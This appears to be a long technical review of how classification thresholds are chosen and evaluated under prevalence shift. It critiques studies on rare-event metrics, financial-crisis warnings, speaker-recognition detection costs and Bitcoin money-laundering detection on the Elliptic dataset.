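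How well a score ranks cases is much easier to estimate than its best threshold. *Beyond Modified Transudates* evaluates a blood-analyser index for diagnosing a viral disease in cats. Across 3,000 resamples of the data, the middle 95% of best thresholds ran from 3.6 to 17.4, while the AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. In the full data, sensitivity and specificity were identical at thresholds of 6.3 and 7.54, which shows how little performance can change as the threshold moves.

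F1 is especially vulnerable to this kind of noise. For a model with no information, flagging every case gives the highest expected F1. But if the highest-scoring case in the sample happens to be positive, a threshold that flags only that case can look better. Lipton and colleagues show that this can happen whenever the sample has fewer than about (1 − π)/π² cases, which is 9,900 at 1% prevalence and 999,000 at 0.1%.

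### Nikolopoulos's test of rare events

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, argues that F1 and MCC are unfit for choosing alarm thresholds when events are very rare, because their best thresholds drift towards an extreme. The proposed replacement contains no prevalence:

$$M=\frac{\text{TPR}}{\alpha\,\text{FPR}+(1-\alpha)}.$$

The institution sets α, between 0 and 1, to express how much it minds false alarms.

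The simulations keep the score distributions for positives and negatives fixed and vary prevalence across five values, from 1% down to one in a million, with 2,000 runs at each. With moderately separated classes, the best threshold for F1 ranged from 0.55 to 0.99 and the best for MCC from 0.53 to 0.99.

Some of this movement is real. For these distributions, the threshold that maximizes F1 is 0.62 at 1% prevalence and 0.87 at one in a million. With a fixed cost ratio of 10, the best threshold moves even further, from 0.53 to 0.90, so an operator with constant costs should want most of this movement.

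The rest is noise. According to one appendix, each run had only 20 positives; according to another, runs had 100 at the higher prevalences and 20 at the lowest. Balanced accuracy shows how large the noise is, because its true best threshold for these distributions is 0.39 at every prevalence, but the best threshold found in the simulations ranged from 0.24 to 0.60. Nikolopoulos also reports a statistically significant trend with prevalence for balanced accuracy and attributes it to the structure of the measure. But balanced accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence, so its true best threshold can't have such a trend. Using fewer positives at the lowest prevalences could have produced the reported trend.

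The second test uses a public dataset of consumer loans, in which 6.64% of the borrowers in the test sample defaulted. Nikolopoulos trained one model, kept its predictions fixed and randomly removed defaulters to lower prevalence in steps to 0.1%, which left 42 defaulters. At each prevalence, he found the best threshold in each of 500 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the same data). The best threshold for F1 ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, and the best for MCC from 0.07 to 0.71. The last column below is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

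| Measure | Width of the range of best thresholds | Relative variation |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| MCC | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Proposed measure, α = 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Proposed measure, α = 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Proposed measure, α = 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

The proposed measure looks stable in the first column mainly because its thresholds are small, averaging 0.01 to 0.04. Relative to their size, they varied more than F1's thresholds at every setting of α. Nikolopoulos replies that variation within such a narrow band would not change the number of reviews much. That depends on how many borrowers have scores in the band, and a large share of them could if most of the portfolio has a low predicted risk.

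Removing defaulters at random is exact label shift, so the model's probabilities were far too high for the remaining data. An F1 threshold of 71% on the old probabilities is equivalent to 3.3% after correction for a prevalence of 0.1%. For comparison, an operator with a constant cost ratio of 10 would have to raise the threshold on the old probabilities from 9% to 88%.

The appendix's proof that F1 collapses also contains an error. It gives the denominator of F1 as 2π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, which omits missed positives. The resulting formula depends only on precision, so at any prevalence the threshold that maximizes it is the one that maximizes precision. The simulations use the correct definition of F1, so their thresholds are unaffected.

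The proposed measure does fit one situation, which Nikolopoulos describes, where the loss from a miss rises roughly as 1/π. A regulator might take this view of defaults in a portfolio that is supposed to be almost free of them. In the worked example, α = 0.50 gives a score threshold of 0.84 at every prevalence. That threshold is best if a miss is as bad as 12 false alarms at 10% prevalence, 67 at 2% and nearly 1,400 at 0.1%. If a miss is always as bad as ten false alarms, the same threshold gives a loss of 220 per 1,000 at 2% prevalence, compared with 200 for flagging nobody. A constant ratio is more realistic for most fraud teams, because the loss from a $500 theft doesn't depend on how common fraud is.

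The choice of α can also mislead. For a lender with a cost ratio of 20, Nikolopoulos's calibration leads to a threshold of about 1%, while the cost-based formula gives 4.8%. They differ because the calibration weights the two error rates only by cost, not by how many borrowers are in each class.

### Re-tuned and fixed thresholds for financial crises

Central banks face both problems when they try to predict financial crises, which are rare and cluster in time. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, compare three ways of turning a model's crisis probability into a warning. The usual way is to choose the threshold that minimizes loss on past data, and to choose it again whenever new data arrive. The second is to fix the threshold beforehand from the policymaker's preferences. If a missed crisis has weight μ and a false alarm has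 weight 1 − μ, the threshold is 1 − μ. This is the cost-based threshold in different notation. For example, μ = 0.8 means a cost ratio of 4 and a threshold of 20%. The third is to fit the model with the same weights and then always use a threshold of 50%.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz's main test repeats an earlier model of financial crises in 28 countries, which estimates the chance of a crisis within the next two years. With μ = 0.8, the re-tuned threshold moved between about 13% and 28% as quarterly data arrived from 2005 to 2009. They object that such a shift could trigger a warning to a government whose own economy had not changed.

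They fitted the model on data up to early 2005 and tested it on the period up to mid-2007. They measured *relative usefulness*, the proportion by which the model reduces the loss compared with the better of always warning and never warning. For μ of 0.7 or more, the fixed threshold scored 0.03 higher on average than the re-tuned one, and the weighted model 0.1 higher. For μ below 0.5, relative usefulness was mostly negative with all three methods, so a policymaker with those preferences would have done better to ignore the model. In a second test, on currency crises in 23 emerging economies, the fixed threshold did clearly better than the re-tuned one for most values of μ.

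The advantage is less certain than these averages suggest. In simulations with 100 to 10,000 observations, the two alternatives did better on average on new data, but they beat re-tuning in only slightly more than half of the runs, and most differences were not statistically significant. Sarlin and von Schweinitz explain that noise moves a re-tuned threshold in a direction that happens to suit the new data about half the time, but the gains in those cases are smaller than the losses in the others. In the 2021 journal version, they describe performance on new data as "similar or better". The evidence that fixing the threshold makes warnings more consistent is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them more accurate.

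Sarlin and von Schweinitz acknowledge that a fixed threshold also depends more on the model's probabilities being right. In their main test, the share of observations that preceded a crisis rose from 22% in the fitting data to 33% in the later data. If the indicators explained that rise, the probabilities would have risen with it and a threshold of 20% would still have been best. If the rise was label shift, the best threshold on the old probabilities would have fallen to about 12.5%.

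## Measuring excess loss against a recalibrated benchmark

Sarlin and von Schweinitz tested their warning thresholds on data from after the fitting period. The same idea gives a general procedure for measuring what a fixed threshold costs:

1. Train the model on past cases, choose the threshold with the lowest loss on other past cases, and freeze both.
2. In each later period, score the new cases with the frozen model and apply the old threshold.
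3. When the true labels arrive, count the misses and false alarms and calculate the loss at the stated cost ratio.
4. Choose a benchmark threshold for the same period and calculate its loss on the same scores.
5. Subtract the benchmark loss from the loss under the old threshold.

Both thresholds act on the same scores, so the difference comes only from where the threshold is.

Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, apply a version of this procedure to Bitcoin money laundering, with two differences that affect what it measures. They retrain the model before every period on the previous ten periods, so their excess loss measures the effect of a threshold that is one period old, not one that has been in place for years. They also choose the threshold on the model's training cases. Models usually separate those cases better than new ones, so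 the threshold can be wrong from the start even if nothing changes. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends keeping some cases out of training for this reason.

Several thresholds can also tie for best on the old data. In the speech deepfake audit, the two error rates were equal at every threshold from 4.97 to 5.44. Zhou and Wang checked both ends of this range and found that the average error on In-the-Wild was 39.5% at one end and 40.2% at the other, so the choice hardly mattered.

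### Why the test data must come later

Many evaluations split the data at random into training and test sets. Both sets then contain the same mixture of periods, so the evaluation can't measure the excess loss from keeping an old threshold.

Suppose an operator has two years of data of equal size, with a prevalence of 10% in the first year and 2% in the second, and the scores follow the two bell curves. If the operator splits the combined data at random, both parts have a prevalence of 6% and the same best threshold, 1.22, so the measured excess loss is about zero. But neither year had a prevalence of 6%, and a threshold of 1.22 would have caused an excess loss of 18 per 1,000 in the first year and 33 per 1,000 in the second. If the operator instead tunes the threshold on the first year and tests it on the second, the measured excess loss is 78 per 1,000, which is what keeping the first year's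 threshold would have caused in the second year.

### Three benchmarks

The size of the excess depends on the benchmark. Suppose prevalence has fallen from 10% to 2% and every score has risen by 0.5. In the period just before, the change was half complete, with a prevalence of 4% and scores up by 0.25. With a cost ratio of 10 and very large samples, the losses in the current period are:

| Threshold | Value | Loss per 1,000 | Excess of the fixed threshold over it |
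|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed since 10% prevalence | 0.95 | 333 | – |
| Refitted on the previous period | 1.69 | 157 | 176 |
| Corrected for the true prevalence only | 1.79 | 144 | 189 |
| Oracle | 2.29 | 119 | 213 |

The gap to the oracle threshold, 213, is the most a better threshold could have saved, but no operator can count on saving that much because it would require perfect hindsight.

The gap to the prevalence-corrected threshold, 189, is the excess loss from ignoring the change in prevalence. The remaining 24 comes from the movement of the scores. In a real system, this remainder would also include any errors in the original calibration. The corrected threshold also requires hindsight, but only for one number, the true prevalence, so chance can do little to lower its loss. The gap to the corrected threshold can be negative, unlike the gap to the oracle. If the scores had fallen by 0.5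 instead of rising, the corrected threshold would have had a loss of 134, compared with 131 for the unchanged threshold.

The gap to the refitted threshold, 176, is what the operator could actually have saved with the labels available at the time. It is the relevant figure for deciding whether regular re-tuning is worthwhile. Bhatt and Sharma refit the threshold on the last two, three, five or seven periods and report the share of the oracle gap that refitting closes:

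$$1-\frac{\text{refitted loss}-\text{oracle loss}}{\text{fixed loss}-\text{oracle loss}}.$$

In the table, that share is 82%. With small samples it can be negative, because noise in the new threshold can add more loss than updating the old one removes. Refitting also depends on labels arriving quickly, and in cancer screening and fraud investigation they often arrive late.

How much an operator can reduce loss in practice also depends on the rule for setting the threshold. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried two usable rules on the naive Bayes model that had an average loss of 0.51 with a fixed threshold. Setting the threshold from the costs, as if the scores were calibrated probabilities, reduced the loss to 0.328. Using the costs to decide what share of cases to flag reduced it to 0.188.

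### Why the oracle looks better than it is

The table assumes very large samples. In a real test period, the analyst searches a limited number of cases for the threshold with the lowest loss, so the oracle threshold and its loss partly reflect chance.

A small example shows the size of the problem. Suppose each period has 4 positives and 96 negatives. In every period, 84 negatives score low, 8 score middle and 4 score high. Each positive has a 1 in 4 chance of scoring middle and otherwise scores high. A miss adds 10 to the loss and a false alarm adds 1.

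Flagging middle and high scores produces 12 false alarms and no misses, for a loss of 12. Flagging only high scores produces 4 false alarms and misses one positive on average, for an average loss of 14. The operator flags middle and high scores, which is the better policy, and nothing ever changes. The true excess loss is therefore zero. But an analyst who picks the better threshold for each period afterwards will see this:

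| Positives that score middle | Chance | Loss, middle and high flagged | Loss, only high flagged | Measured excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 42% | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 26% | 12 | 24 or more | 0 |

The measured excess loss averages 2.5 per period, about a fifth of the operator's loss, even though no one could have done better without knowing the labels in advance.

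The same thing happens with any scores. Write $\hat L(t)$ for the loss measured on a sample and $L(t)$ for the true loss. The lowest point of the measured curve can't be above the measured loss at the truly best threshold, so on average

$$E\Big[\min_t \hat L(t)\Big] \le \min_t L(t).$$

When prevalence stays at 10% in the two-bell-curve example, with 1,000 cases per period, the random-walk approximation used earlier for re-tuning gives a measured excess of between 20 and 25 per 1,000. That is about as large as the true excess of 23 per 1,000 when prevalence falls from 10% to 5%. An analyst with one such period couldn't use the average excess alone to tell the two situations apart. Cutting the bias to a quarter of its size takes about eight times as many cases.

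In the depression-questionnaire study, Levis and colleagues found almost all the bias in sensitivity, and specificity was biased by no more than 1 percentage point. Only a tenth of the participants had depression, so sensitivity depended on far fewer people than specificity did and was more affected by chance.

### Ways to remove the bias

The most direct check is a *no-shift control*. The analyst holds back some cases from the tuning period, draws samples from them, each the size of a test period, and runs the same procedure on each sample. In the small example, the average excess in the control would be 2.5, so an average of 2.5 in later periods would not be evidence of a shift. The control is only approximate if positives have become rarer, because the noise depends on the number of positives.

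Another remedy is to split each period's cases, choose the benchmark threshold on one half and compare losses on the other, then swap the halves. This replaces the upward bias with a smaller downward one. In the small example, suppose the analyst chooses the threshold on one period's cases and tests it on another's. In 32% of periods the analyst picks the worse threshold, so the benchmark's average loss is 12.6 and the measured excess is −0.6. (Halving a period instead would leave fewer positives and usually make the choice worse.)

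Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, found both biases in a closely related measurement, the difference between a model's loss and its loss after the best possible recalibration. They built test problems with known answers from real classifiers. For one common measure of calibration error, most methods that fitted the recalibration on the evaluation data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while methods that fitted it on separate folds overestimated it in 13% to 34%. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists for their measure, even in the simplest setting. Reporting both the oracle figure and the split-data figure therefore makes sense, since on average the true excess lies between them.

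An analyst can also smooth the loss curve before looking for its lowest point, so that one oddly placed positive can't create a deep dip. *cutpointr* (2020) describes software that offers several ways to do this, including fitting smooth curves to the performance measure and averaging the best cut-offs from many resamples. Smoothing makes the benchmark less noisy, but it can put the threshold in the wrong place if the real curve has a sharp bend.

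These remedies help little if a period has very few errors. Brümmer and de Villiers (2013), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, use a rule of thumb from speaker recognition called Doddington's Rule of 30, which requires at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms at the threshold of interest. In the worked example at 2% prevalence, the threshold of 0.95 misses 14.6% of positives, so 30 misses would take about 205 positives, or more than 10,000 cases. An operator whose periods have fewer cases should combine several before looking for a benchmark.

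### Differences and ratios

Once every period has two losses, the analyst has to summarize them. Here are four made-up periods with the same number of cases:

| Period | Fixed threshold | Benchmark | Excess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 260 | 200 | 60 | 1.3 |
| B | 210 | 150 | 60 | 1.4 |
| C | 140 | 100 | 40 | 1.4 |
| D | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10.0 |

The average excess is 44.5. The *ratio of average losses* is 157.5 ÷ 113, or 1.39, so the fixed threshold added 39% to the total loss. The *average of the per-period ratios* is 3.5, which seems to mean that the threshold more than tripled the loss.

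The average of the four ratios and the ratio of average losses differ because of period D. D accounts for only 10% of the total excess loss, but its ratio is huge because its benchmark loss is only 2. The ratio of average losses weights each period's ratio by its benchmark loss, so D has little effect on it. The average of the ratios is a poor guide to policy because a single case can halve it. If D had one more positive, scoring below both thresholds, both its losses would rise by 10, and the average of the ratios would fall from 3.5 to 1.65, while the ratio of average losses would stay at 1.39.

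Luck in an oracle benchmark makes the problem worse by producing some very small denominators. In the small example with no shift, the ratio of average losses is 1.27 and the average of the ratios is 1.63. Bhatt and Sharma report 1.51 and 1.97 for the same two measures at a cost ratio of 10. Berta and colleagues avoided averaging relative errors because such errors "explode on nearly calibrated classifiers", and used a ratio of sums for one of their summaries instead.

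Even the ratio of average losses can mislead, because a worse model can have a lower ratio. A model with a loss of 100 under the fixed threshold and 50 under the benchmark has a ratio of 2. A model with losses of 200 and 134 has a ratio of about 1.5, but its loss is higher under both thresholds and its excess is 66 rather than 50.

Absolute excess is usually the most useful figure, because an operator can compare it with the cost of re-tuning. It should be given per 1,000 cases if periods differ in size, or the busiest periods will dominate. Ferrer suggests another scale, which divides the loss by the loss from flagging everybody or flagging nobody, whichever is lower. The result equals 1 minus Sarlin and von Schweinitz's relative usefulness. The denominator depends only on the costs and the class mix, so it doesn't shrink when the benchmark's loss is low by chance.

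### The moving-block bootstrap

An average over periods also needs a margin of error. The ordinary bootstrap draws periods at random with replacement, calculates their average, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the average varies. This method treats the periods as independent, but a threshold that is wrong this month is usually wrong next month too.

The *moving-block bootstrap* draws runs of consecutive periods instead. With 12 periods and blocks of 3, the analyst picks one of the ten possible runs (periods 1–3, 2–4 and so on) at random, does this four times, and joins the runs into a new series of 12. Each new series gives one average, and the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval.

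For example, suppose the excess is 60 in periods 5, 6 and 7 and zero in the other nine. Drawing single periods gives a standard error of 7.5, which treats the three bad periods as independent. Drawing blocks of 3 gives 10.4, because blocks keep neighboring periods together and so reflect that the bad periods were a single episode.

Blocks have to be long enough to cover the dependence between periods, but longer blocks leave fewer separate pieces of evidence. Bhatt and Sharma try lengths of 3, 5 and 7 periods, with 5,000 repetitions each, and get similar standard errors. But their training windows cover ten periods, so thresholds for periods up to nine apart share some training data. Even their longest blocks may therefore be too short.

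The bootstrap also doesn't correct for an oracle threshold that fits chance variation in the sample. When the analyst chooses that threshold on the same cases used to measure the loss, the excess can't be negative in any period. The average across periods is then above zero unless every period's excess is zero, and so is nearly every bootstrap average. An interval that excludes zero is therefore weak evidence of a shift. A better test is whether the interval excludes the excess found in a no-shift control.

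### Actual and minimum detection cost

Speaker-recognition researchers have compared fixed thresholds with oracle thresholds since the 1990s. Their systems decide whether two recordings come from the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly evaluates these systems and scores them by a *detection cost function* (DCF), which has the same formula as the misclassification loss used here. The evaluator assumes a prevalence for the intended application, and this may differ from the share of matching pairs in the test data.

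Each system gets an *actual* detection cost, which uses a threshold set without the test labels, and a *minimum* detection cost, which uses the best threshold the evaluator can find with those labels. A high minimum means that the system separates matching and non-matching voices poorly, which no change of threshold can fix. A large gap between the two costs means that a different threshold would produce better decisions from the same scores. Brümmer and de Villiers consider a system very well calibrated if the gap is small.

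In NIST's speaker recognition evaluations from 1997 to 2010, teams submitted yes-or-no decisions, so each had to choose its own threshold, often by tuning it on older data. From 2012, according to *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013), teams had to submit likelihood ratios instead. The evaluator can then set the threshold at the likelihood ratio required for any assumed costs and prevalence. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) used equal costs and prevalences of 1% and 5%, so the required ratios were 99 and 19.

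This change also altered what the gap measures. With a team's own old threshold, the gap was between a fixed threshold and the oracle. With likelihood ratios, the threshold already accounts for the stated prevalence, so the gap is between a prevalence-corrected threshold and the oracle. In the earlier table of benchmarks, the first gap is 213 per 1,000 and the second is 24 per 1,000. A small gap in a modern evaluation therefore does not show that an operator can safely leave a threshold alone when prevalence changes.

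Researchers now evaluate fake-speech detectors with the same pair of measures. In *QBFF*, Firc, Innan and colleagues (2026) describe the gap between the two as the additional cost of using the fixed threshold instead of the best one. When they ran part of their detector on a quantum processor, it had a lower equal error rate than the conventional version but a higher average actual cost. Comparing the two versions on ranking alone would therefore have favoured the one with costlier decisions.

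In *WeDefense* (2026), a recalibration fitted on a separate development set reduced one detector's actual cost on new data from 0.417 to 0.224. Recalibration only shifts and stretches the scores, which leaves their order and the minimum cost unchanged, so the entire reduction comes from better decisions. A second detector's actual cost fell from 0.741 to 0.283 on the development set, but only from 0.887 to 0.723 on new data. The improvement was larger on the development set partly because the recalibration was fitted to that data.

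The gap is a poor measure of quality on its own. A system that gives every case a likelihood ratio of 1 has no gap, because no threshold could make it useful. *SpAArSIST* (2026) therefore combines the gap with the actual cost and a measure of calibration when it ranks detectors for reliability. The minimum cost is also incomplete on its own, because it doesn't measure how well a system's threshold was set. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) describes a contest that scored speaker verification only by minimum cost and equal error rate, so entrants never had to show that they could set a threshold.

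The minimum also depends on how many thresholds the evaluator may choose. In 2021, NIST used one threshold for all recording conditions together. Separate thresholds for each condition would have given a minimum at least as low from the same scores, and so a gap at least as large. The same applies to a system that operates over many periods. Comparing it with the best single threshold for all periods, chosen in hindsight, shows whether the operator chose badly at the start. If the evaluator instead chooses a new threshold for each period, the gap also includes the loss from not adjusting to every change, and chance variation in the data inflates it more.

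## A test on Bitcoin money-laundering detection

Bhatt and Sharma compared historical thresholds with oracle thresholds at successive time steps in real Bitcoin transaction data. They found large excess losses and attributed them mainly to badly placed thresholds rather than weaker predictions. But other causes could explain much of the excess, and some of the study's own tables count against its explanation.

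### The Elliptic dataset

The data come from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, released 203,769 transactions, each with 166 features such as its fee and the number of addresses involved. Transactions started by entities such as scammers, ransomware groups or terrorist organizations are illicit, and those started by entities such as exchanges or miners are licit. Elliptic labelled 4,545 transactions as illicit and 42,019 as licit, and left the rest unlabelled.

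Bhatt and Sharma used only the 46,564 labelled transactions, of which 9.8% are illicit. That share depends on which entities Elliptic could identify, so it isn't the prevalence of crime on Bitcoin.

The transactions fall into 49 time steps about two weeks apart. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, matched them to the public Bitcoin ledger and found that they date from January 2016 to October 2017. Each step contains only linked transactions that appeared within three hours of each other, not two weeks of traffic. An average step has about 950 labelled transactions, 93 of them illicit. A single criminal service can start many of those 93, so they may provide far fewer than 93 independent observations.

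### The rolling test

Bhatt and Sharma's main model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. For each step, they retrained it on the previous ten steps, chose a threshold on the same cases, and compared that threshold with the step's oracle threshold. They used cost ratios of 10 and 25, which they judged plausible but did not estimate from data.

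They repeated the test with XGBoost, a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees. In this table a false alarm counts as 1, and the losses are averages per time step:

| Model | Cost ratio | Loss, historical threshold | Loss, oracle | Excess | Ratio of average losses | Average of per-step ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10 | 202 | 134 | 69 | 1.51 | 1.97 |
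| Logistic regression | 25 | 360 | 205 | 154 | 1.75 | 2.23 |
| XGBoost | 10 | 114 | 61 | 53 | 1.87 | 3.67 |
| XGBoost | 25 | 274 | 101 | 172 | 2.70 | 7.58 |

Even with the historical threshold, both models were well worth using. On an average step, flagging nobody would give a loss of about 930 at a cost ratio of 10, and flagging everybody would give about 860 at either ratio.

Bhatt and Sharma emphasize the last column, where the problem looks worst. The intercept of each of their regressions is the average logarithm of the per-step ratio, and converting it back gives a typical ratio of 1.58 at a cost ratio of 10 and 1.72 at 25. These are much closer to the ratios of average losses than to the averages in the last column, which are probably raised by a few extreme steps.

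For XGBoost, one step may account for most of the difference. The bootstrap interval around the average ratio of 7.58 runs from 2.45 to 7.99, and the interval around 3.67 runs from 1.59 to 3.87. Both estimates are near the top of their intervals. That would happen if the first or last step had a very large ratio, because a moving-block bootstrap rarely draws the ends of a series.

The study reports 48 test steps for logistic regression and 47 for XGBoost, but with ten steps of training data, only 39 steps (11 to 49) can be tested. Testing probably began earlier. Starting at step 2, with much shorter training periods at first, would give 48 test steps, and the first models would then have learned from one or two snapshots.

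Bhatt and Sharma also suggest that a better model can make the threshold problem worse. XGBoost's ratios are higher than logistic regression's, but mainly because its oracle losses are so low. At a cost ratio of 10, XGBoost has both a lower loss and a lower excess. At 25, its excess is slightly higher (172 against 154, with widely overlapping intervals), but its total loss is still 24% lower.

### Random and forward splits

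The study also trained each model once and tested it in two ways. The random split mixes all 49 steps and tests on 30% of the transactions. The forward split trains on steps 1 to 34 and tests on steps 35 to 49. Bhatt and Sharma report total losses, but the two test sets differ in size, so the losses below are per 1,000 transactions. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which uses the same forward split, reports 16,670 labelled transactions in the later steps, compared with about 13,970 in a random 30%. PR-AUC is the area under a plot of precision against recall, and unlike AUC it depends on prevalence.

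| Model | Split | AUC | PR-AUC | Loss, cost ratio 10 | Loss, cost ratio 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Random | 0.966 | 0.769 | 192 | 292 |
| Logistic regression | Forward | 0.892 | 0.362 | 321 | 455 |
| XGBoost | Random | 0.996 | 0.978 | 60 | 101 |
| XGBoost | Forward | 0.935 | 0.789 | 209 | 451 |

Bhatt and Sharma write that test loss nearly doubles for logistic regression. Loss per transaction rises by less, 67% at a cost ratio of 10 and 56% at 25. That is still a serious deterioration, especially since only 6.5% of the later transactions are illicit, so the model has fewer illicit ones to miss.

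But the forward split doesn't show that the threshold caused the increase. AUC fell for both models, so both became worse at ranking transactions. The study reports no oracle loss for either split, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from worse ranking and how much from the threshold.

The study also reports that losses on the forward split converge across models, and presents this as a sign that the decision rule matters more than the model. But the losses converge only at a cost ratio of 25, where XGBoost's loss is less than 1% lower, whereas at a ratio of 10 it is 35% lower.

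XGBoost may have lost most of its advantage at a cost ratio of 25 because its threshold of 38% let too many illicit transactions through. If the scores were calibrated, the best threshold would be 1/26, or about 4%. *AMLworld-Compact* used an even higher threshold, 61%, on these test data. Its combination of two tree-based models caught 73% of illicit transactions with a precision of 90%, which means about 292 misses and 88 false alarms. The misses account for 99% of the loss at a cost ratio of 25.

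### Does prevalence explain the gap?

Bhatt and Sharma say the historical threshold is often wrong because prevalence and the spread of scores keep changing. They write that when prevalence falls, the best threshold falls too, because false positives become more costly relative to false negatives.

With a fixed model under label shift, the best threshold instead rises as prevalence falls. But the study retrains its model at every step, and if the new probabilities are calibrated for current conditions, the best threshold doesn't move. A threshold on miscalibrated scores could still fall for other reasons, such as the retrained model giving lower scores overall.

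The study's own averages hardly show a fall. Bhatt and Sharma sorted the 48 steps into thirds by the share of illicit transactions. Here r is the cost ratio:

| Third of steps | Average illicit share | Threshold, r = 10 | Threshold, r = 25 | Loss ratio, r = 10 | Loss ratio, r = 25 | Excess, r = 10 | Excess, r = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.2% | 0.192 | 0.108 | 1.64 | 1.88 | 32 | 79 |
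| Middle | 10.0% | 0.203 | 0.083 | 2.13 | 2.38 | 132 | 321 |
| High | 22.5% | 0.206 | 0.090 | 2.12 | 2.43 | 41 | 63 |

At a cost ratio of 10, the threshold is only slightly lower in the low-prevalence steps, and at a ratio of 25 it is highest in those steps. In any case, the threshold came from the previous ten steps, so it couldn't reflect the prevalence of the step being tested.

The table also contradicts the study's main text, which says that steps with low prevalence have higher loss ratios. In the table, those steps have the lowest loss ratios at both cost ratios.

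The excess losses are even harder to explain by label shift. Bhatt and Sharma found that about two-thirds of the total comes from the middle third of steps, where the illicit share is 10.0%. That is close to the average for the whole dataset, so a threshold tuned on past data should do best there. In the worked example with two bell curves, a threshold tuned at 10% prevalence causes no excess loss at 10%, but an excess of about 73 per 1,000 cases at both 2.2% and 22.5%.

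They reply that excess is greatest when prevalence is changing. That is possible, because a step with 10% illicit transactions could follow ten steps with a very different share. But sorting steps by prevalence doesn't measure how much prevalence has changed.

Their regressions come closer to measuring it. They relate the logarithm of the loss ratio to three standardized features of each step: its prevalence, the change in prevalence since training, and the spread of its scores (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles).

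| Feature of the step | Effect, r = 10 | p-value | Effect, r = 25 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.009 | 0.93 | 0.063 | 0.46 |
| Change in prevalence | 0.181 | 0.08 | 0.205 | 0.09 |
| Spread of scores | −0.149 | 0.049 | −0.248 | 0.01 |

When a step's scores are one standard deviation more spread out, its loss ratio is about 14% lower at a cost ratio of 10 and 22% lower at a cost ratio of 25. A one-standard-deviation change in prevalence is associated with a loss ratio about 20% higher, but the evidence for that is weaker. Together, the three features explain only 9% to 14% of the variation.

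An operator can't know the spread of scores in a step before the step happens. When Bhatt and Sharma used the spread in the training data instead, its effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the effect of the change in prevalence also weakened (p-values of 0.61 and 0.70). The regressions give little evidence that prevalence is the main cause, although 48 steps are too few to rule it out.

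Some of the prevalence figures are also doubtful. The study describes a steady decline from 14.3% in steps 1 to 10 to 5.3% in steps 41 to 49, and its table puts 31,958 labelled transactions in steps 1 to 30. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) counts only 29,894 in steps 1 to 34, which, added to the 16,670 in *AMLworld-Compact*, gives exactly 46,564. *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2025) notes that the first six steps have fewer than ten illicit transactions among thousands, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 14.3% over the first ten.

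Maganti reports that 11.6% of labelled transactions are illicit in the first 34 steps and 6.5% in the last 15. Prevalence fell between the two parts, but it seems to have varied widely along the way.

### Thresholds chosen on cases the model had already seen

Excess loss can also appear when nothing has changed. A flexible model can learn its training cases so well that the two classes' scores hardly overlap. Suppose it gives every illicit training transaction a score above 0.6 and every licit one a score below 0.3. Every threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 then has a training loss of zero, whatever the cost ratio. The choice among them is arbitrary, and the chosen threshold may work poorly on new transactions, whose scores are less extreme.

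XGBoost's thresholds fit this pattern. For the forward split they were 0.49 at a cost ratio of 10 and 0.38 at 25, five and ten times the values for calibrated probabilities. At a cost ratio of 25, a threshold of 0.38 leaves alone a transaction with a 30% chance of being illicit, although the expected loss from doing so is more than ten times the expected loss from flagging it. (Giving illicit cases extra weight in training would also raise the scores and the threshold, but a threshold should still respond strongly to the cost ratio.)

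Logistic regression is less flexible, and its thresholds, about 0.20 and 0.08, were closer to the calibrated values. Overfitting probably accounts for a smaller share of its excess loss.

The oracle's luck adds to the gap for both models. In the worked example, which had 1,000 cases per period and 10% prevalence, this luck alone produced an apparent excess of 20 to 25 per 1,000 cases. The study's excess for logistic regression at a cost ratio of 10 is about 72 per 1,000, so the same amount of luck would account for roughly a third of it.

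The comparison is rough. The example has the same AUC as the study's average for logistic regression, 0.92, but its losses are higher, so the oracle may also gain more from luck in the example. On the other hand, the Elliptic transactions come in linked clusters. If one service starts 40 illicit transactions with similar scores, a small move of the threshold can catch or miss all 40, so the oracle gains more from luck than it would with independent cases.

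### Why refitting didn't help

Bhatt and Sharma kept the same model and refitted the threshold on the last two, three, five or seven steps. They then averaged the share of the gap that refitting closed at each step. Some steps have almost no gap, so a small extra loss there becomes a huge negative percentage. The table also gives the share calculated from the average losses, which avoids this problem.

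| Steps used | Cost ratio | Loss after refitting | Gap closed, average of steps | Gap closed, from average losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 222 | −137% | −29% |
| 3 | 10 | 198 | −5% | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 197 | 2% | 7% |
| 7 | 10 | 202 | −5% | 0% |
| 2 | 25 | 443 | −3,536% | −54% |
| 3 | 25 | 372 | −176% | −8% |
| 5 | 25 | 382 | −38% | −15% |
| 7 | 25 | 369 | −111% | −6% |

Refitting the threshold on two steps made results worse on either calculation, and refitting on more steps helped little. At a cost ratio of 25, refitting never beat the historical threshold.

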